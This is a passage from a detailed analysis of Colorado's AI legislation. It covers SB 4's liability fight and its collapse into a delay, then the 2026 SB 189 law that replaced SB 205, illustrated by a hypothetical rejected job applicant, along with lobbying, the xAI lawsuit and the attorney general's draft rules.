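As introduced, SB 4 also had a safe harbor that protected developers when a customer misused their product. Suppose the developer had sold the tool only for ranking warehouse workers, and the logistics company used it to choose managers. The developer would have escaped joint liability if it proved that this misuse had caused the violation and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. It would also have had to show that it could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited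 it in its disclosures. It would still have been liable for any share that was its own fault.

| Rule | Most the developer could have to pay | Most the logistics company could have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Division by fault | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, if the developer proves misuse under the safe harbor | $30,000 | $100,000, because the exception protected only developers |

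The safe harbor would not have helped a developer whose tool discriminated when used as intended. But without it, a developer could have had to pay for a customer's share of the fault even if it had prohibited the customer's misuse. The rule also exposed deployers, so the logistics company could have had to pay the developer's $30,000. The 2026 law would instead divide liability by fault, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

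The bill Rodriguez introduced on Thursday, August 21, already included joint liability and the safe harbor. Both provisions remained, word for word, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* as the first committee amended it that afternoon. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, however, reported that he created joint liability in an amendment late on Sunday.

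Rodriguez removed the safe harbor on Sunday, according to The Sum & Substance and Simon. Simon places the removal in the Senate's floor debate, and the list of amendments in FastDemocracy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) shows that the Senate adopted several on the floor on August 24. Technology companies had therefore had four days to study joint liability, but only one night to consider it without the safe harbor's exception for misuse.

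### Two explanations of the collapse

By Monday morning the agreement was failing. Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment to save the deal, according to Simon, but it was too late. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." Titone said that "we had a good thing going" until tech companies demanded unreasonable influence over the drafting. She said they had called liability a non-starter because they did not want to be responsible for their products.

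Industry leaders agreed that liability was the obstacle but defended their refusal, warning that AI development would leave Colorado because no other American jurisdiction had such a provision. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the proposal meant "higher legal risks for all businesses." Some states still applied joint and several liability to ordinary injury cases, so the companies' argument was stronger as an objection to a special rule for AI, particularly one that covered any violation of law the tool facilitated, not only discrimination.

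Organizations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply with SB 205 by February. They and the state agencies facing Polis's $5 million estimate had a reason to want a delay regardless of what happened to the liability clause.

These explanations largely fit together. Large tech companies did refuse the liability rule, as Rodriguez and Titone said, but the companies said they had never been part of Sunday's agreement. Rodriguez also had trouble winning support in the Senate. He had needed a remade committee to get the bill to the floor, and by Monday he faced likely defeat there, even though Democrats held 23 of the 35 seats.

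Axios Denver analyzed state records and found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape SB 4. Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of tech chief executives each hired more than one. Simon quotes this count but then attributes "more than 150 lobbyists" to the industry. Axios gave a lower figure and did not say that all of them worked for one side. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Democrat, told her colleagues that they had all witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage."

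### SB 4 becomes a delay

On Monday, August 25, Rodriguez replaced his rewrite of SB 205 with a delay. As passed by the Senate, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) changed February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026, throughout SB 205 and left the law's duties unchanged. June 30 was the latest start date allowed by the bill's title, which had set that limit from the beginning.

Rodriguez told the Senate that he could not find a solution everyone would accept, and that he had seen the building "come apart at the seams" three times over this policy. In the same speech, he defended the principle behind his abandoned bill, asking whether a company should "ever be held to account" when its AI system determines who gets a job or a promotion, how much rent tenants pay, and who receives medical care.

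Simon argues that the delay was not a victory for the industry, because every duty in SB 205 survived and Rodriguez had already offered a delay of about three months. But that offer was part of a bill that would have replaced SB 205. The new date gave companies a full legislative session in which to change the law before it applied to them, which they had not had in May. Furman thanked Rodriguez for the extra time, and Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said it would let everyone work on "practical solutions." Bridges, whom Rodriguez had taken off the Appropriations Committee two days earlier, said he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years.

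Titone took her name off SB 4 that night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said. She voted against the delay in the House Appropriations Committee, which approved it 8–3, and urged other members to reject it. Bacon stayed on as the House sponsor. Michael Carter, a House Democrat who had run a competing bill with industry support, said the delay would give legislators "some breathing room."

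The House passed the bill 48–14 on Tuesday, August 26, with all but two of the no votes coming from Democrats, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The Sun gave the Senate vote as 29–3, while The Sum & Substance gave it as 32–2. Both are probably right, because Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) shows that the Senate passed the bill on Monday and again on Tuesday, after the House had amended it. The Sum & Substance was reporting Monday's vote. The Sun's figures add up to 32 senators, which matches the Colorado General Assembly's *Adjournment Sine Die* (2025), which records 32 senators voting and three not voting on the resolution that ended the session on Tuesday. Polis signed the delay on August 28.

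## The 2026 law that replaced it

The August delay gave legislators until June 30, 2026, to change SB 205 before it took effect. On the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Polis appointed a working group that included business and consumer representatives, rather than leave the first draft to Rodriguez again. The group met over about six months, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Most of the talks were private, so outsiders cannot trace what each side conceded.

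In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group published its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The draft dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Rodriguez had already proposed most of these cuts in SB 318 and SB 4. Companies would instead have to tell people when software helped decide something important about them, explain a bad outcome, correct wrong data and offer a human review, which SB 4 had not included.

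On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block SB 205, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on April 24. It argued that SB 205 denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI and Weiser then jointly asked for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from enforcing SB 205, or any replacement passed that session, over violations that occurred before the ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction or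 within two weeks after it. The order did not address whether the act was constitutional.

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman, a fellow Denver Democrat, introduced SB 189 on May 1, twelve days before the session had to end. Their co-sponsors included Mark Baisley, the Republican who had tried to repeal SB 205 in August, and Titone, who had taken her name off SB 4. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) described the bill as virtually identical to the working group's draft, with one exception.

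That exception was the right to cure. The draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notified them, unless they had broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. Rodriguez called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card." His bill cut the period to 60 days, let the attorney general decide whether a cure was possible, and ended the right on January 1, 2030, by which time he thought companies should know how to give a disclosure.

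### SB 205 and SB 189 compared

SB 189 regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used to make or guide a decision about someone. The table compares SB 205 with the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that makes a consequential decision, or assists in one and could alter the outcome | ADMT whose output is more than a minimal factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome |
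| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice before the decision | The AI's role and purpose, and how to reach the company | That the company uses ADMT, and how to learn more; a public posting or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role; on request, the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data |
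| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the decision |
| Liability for discrimination | No special rule | Divided by fault; developers do not pay for uses they did not intend, market or contract for |
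| Right to cure | None, but curing a violation was part of a defense | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure possible, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act | Same |

Summaries differ on enforcement, the last row of the table. The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026) reported that the attorney general would enforce SB 189 under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The enacted text instead names the Consumer Protection Act and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. People could already bring private lawsuits under the Anti-Discrimination Act, and SB 189 now sets how fault is divided in them.

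The two laws' tests for scope are similar, but SB 189 has large exemptions. It covers decisions about health care and insurance, but most hospitals and doctors in Colorado need only give patients a general notice that they use the technology it regulates. They have further duties when they use it in hiring or to decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms automatically comply with SB 189 in their insurance business. Banks got the exclusion for fraud prevention that they had sought since 2025.

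The 2026 law applies to organizations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC*. Small businesses therefore lost the partial exemption they had under SB 24-205, but the new law imposes far fewer duties on them.

SB 189 replaces SB 205 on January 1, 2027. It did not change SB 205's start date of June 30, 2026, so SB 205 was still formally due to apply for the six months in between. The court's order kept Weiser from enforcing SB 205 during that period, so the act never operated in practice.

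### The rejected applicant under SB 189

Suppose Ana applies to the logistics company in February 2027, and its tool again scores her 52, below the 60 she needs. The developer must have told the company what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and its known risks and limits. Neither company has to check whether the tool discriminates.

The logistics company can notify her through a link on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the score's role in it, and explain her rights. Unlike SB 205, SB 189 does not mention the reasons for a rejection, so what she learns depends heavily on the attorney general's rules.

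If the tool wrongly recorded a two-year gap in her work history, Ana can have the gap corrected but cannot demand a new score. She can ask for a human review, and the reviewer must look at the primary evidence, such as her application, rather than default to the score. The company can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable. This gives companies more room to refuse than SB 205's standard of technical feasibility, because they could cite the cost of a review.

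Ana cannot sue under SB 189. She can complain to the attorney general, who will usually give the company 60 days to comply. If she can prove discrimination, she can sue under the Anti-Discrimination Act. The developer and the logistics company would then each owe only their own share of her loss.

The developer would owe nothing under SB 189's liability section if it had sold the tool only for ranking warehouse workers and the company had used it to choose managers. This protects developers more than the safe harbor in SB 4 would have, because the safe harbor left them liable for their own share of the fault. In return, SB 189 generally voids contracts that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination.

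### The hearing, the votes and the signing

On a Colorado Chamber podcast released as he introduced the bill, Rodriguez called it "more just like a notice bill" but said he was comfortable with it, since "sometimes when not everybody's happy, you're in a good place." At the committee hearing on May 5, however, he said, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." He had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination.

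He told The Sum & Substance that he expected liability to make developers careful before they sold a product. The ban on shifting liability by contract supports his view, because developers cannot simply pass the risk to their customers. But the incentive works only if people sue. Ana would have to suspect discrimination and prove it, without the impact assessment that SB 205 would have required.

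The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses for the May 5 hearing. Twelve supported the bill, ten asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Education Association, an association of school executives, and Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, who had opposed SB 318. Those who asked for amendments included two local labor groups and Consumer Reports.

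Loren Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president and a member of the working group, praised the negotiations as proof that the right people could solve a complex problem. But she testified in favor of amending the bill, perhaps because Rodriguez had shortened the cure period. Another member, Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, supported the bill. He warned that changes the working group had not agreed to could upset a compromise in which all sides had made concessions.

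Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations, said businesses viewed the bill as "slightly better than 205." She said liability had been the hardest issue and that companies of all sizes could manage the new requirements. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and civic groups that formed after the working group finished, was "cautiously optimistic" because the bill offered a way to hold developers and businesses accountable.

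The committee approved the bill 5–0, and both chambers passed it by an overwhelming majority, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The co-sponsors included Amabile, who had voted against SB 4 in August, and Bridges, whom Rodriguez had removed from her committee. Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended.

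The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized the new law in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) for dropping the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objected to the many exempt industries and the lack of a right to sue, though SB 205 had also banned private suits.

At the signing, Rodriguez called his 2024 law "pretty aggressive." He told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Those appear to be his latest reported comments. Term limits reportedly kept him from running again in 2026, so his time in the Senate would end in January 2027, when SB 189 takes effect.

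### Was it the money?

Rodriguez had given a harsher explanation at the May 5 hearing, saying technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money" on the issue, enough to build a new wing on the Capitol. Colorado Newsline reported no figure from him. The lobbying was heavy, with about 150 lobbyists working on SB 4 alone, and it probably lost him votes in August 2025.

But some of the most important opposition came from officials in Rodriguez's own party. Polis asked for major changes on the day he signed SB 205, and later supported a 10-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC. Within a month of the signing, Weiser promised to revise the law, and in 2025 he asked for a delay. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described him as "already skeptical of the Act." Schools and small technology firms also had reason to want a weaker law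 because they worried about the cost of complying.

Federal opposition also mattered, although Rodriguez was inconsistent about how much. He first said that he did not write the bill to meet federal concerns and that xAI's lawsuit had no merit. A few days later, he told the committee that SB 189 reflected the Trump administration's decision to take another direction on AI. The lawsuit cannot explain the main cuts, because the working group published them before xAI sued. Trump's 2025 executive order against "excessive state regulation" of AI came earlier and could have influenced the group.

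These causes are hard to separate from money. Technology executives and investors had complained to Polis before the June 2024 letter promising revisions, and companies could pay lobbyists to repeat the objections of schools and startups. But money was only one cause, and Rodriguez's explanation leaves out too much. The governor wanted to rewrite the law and the attorney general did not want to enforce it as written, so it would have been vulnerable even without the lobbying.

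### The attorney general's rules and the xAI case

SB 189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanations companies must give people and on correction and human review. It also lets him clarify when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which revived the dispute over "substantial factor."

Weiser published draft rules on August 11 with two alternative tests for material influence. The choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

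A revised draft followed on October 6. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, supported Weiser's choice between the two tests but objected to how he applied it. Crenshaw (2026) explained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft presumed a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about a person and the outcome was consistent with that output. Ana's low score and rejection would trigger this presumption. The company could rebut it, for example by showing that a recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

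Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a recruiter might independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That can happen, but without a presumption, employers could decide for themselves whether their recruiters had acted independently. Consumer and labor groups had feared this loophole since 2024.

The draft also let companies rebut the presumption by applying a cut-off consistently. Crenshaw wanted to go further and exclude tools that apply criteria that people set in advance. Ana's employer interviews only applicants who score at least 60, so her rights could depend on whether the final rules let a company rely on a cut-off based on the tool's own score.

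Two other provisions would help Ana find out what happened. The company would have to name the sources of her data and, if she asked, give her the score. Crenshaw considered naming sources unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wanted them to disclose only categories of sources. He said revealing scores could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a model operates. He also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the rules were final. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that would not bind later decisions.

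Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also asked for changes and more time at the public hearing on October 26. Consumer advocates wanted stricter rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility." There was no sign of final rules by November 20, when Zweifel-Keegan reviewed the law's requirements.

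The xAI case is on hold until those rules are final. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected xAI to seek an injunction by June 11, but the court's order reads more naturally as giving xAI 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the pause on enforcement was still in place on October 8. xAI may have to rewrite its complaint, since SB 189 removed much of what the company had challenged.

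As worded, the order protects every company, not only xAI. Unless it changes, SB 189 will take effect on January 1, 2027, but Weiser's office will be unable to act on violations from the law's first weeks, and possibly from a much longer period. That would give businesses part of the grace period they asked for, whatever the final rules provide.
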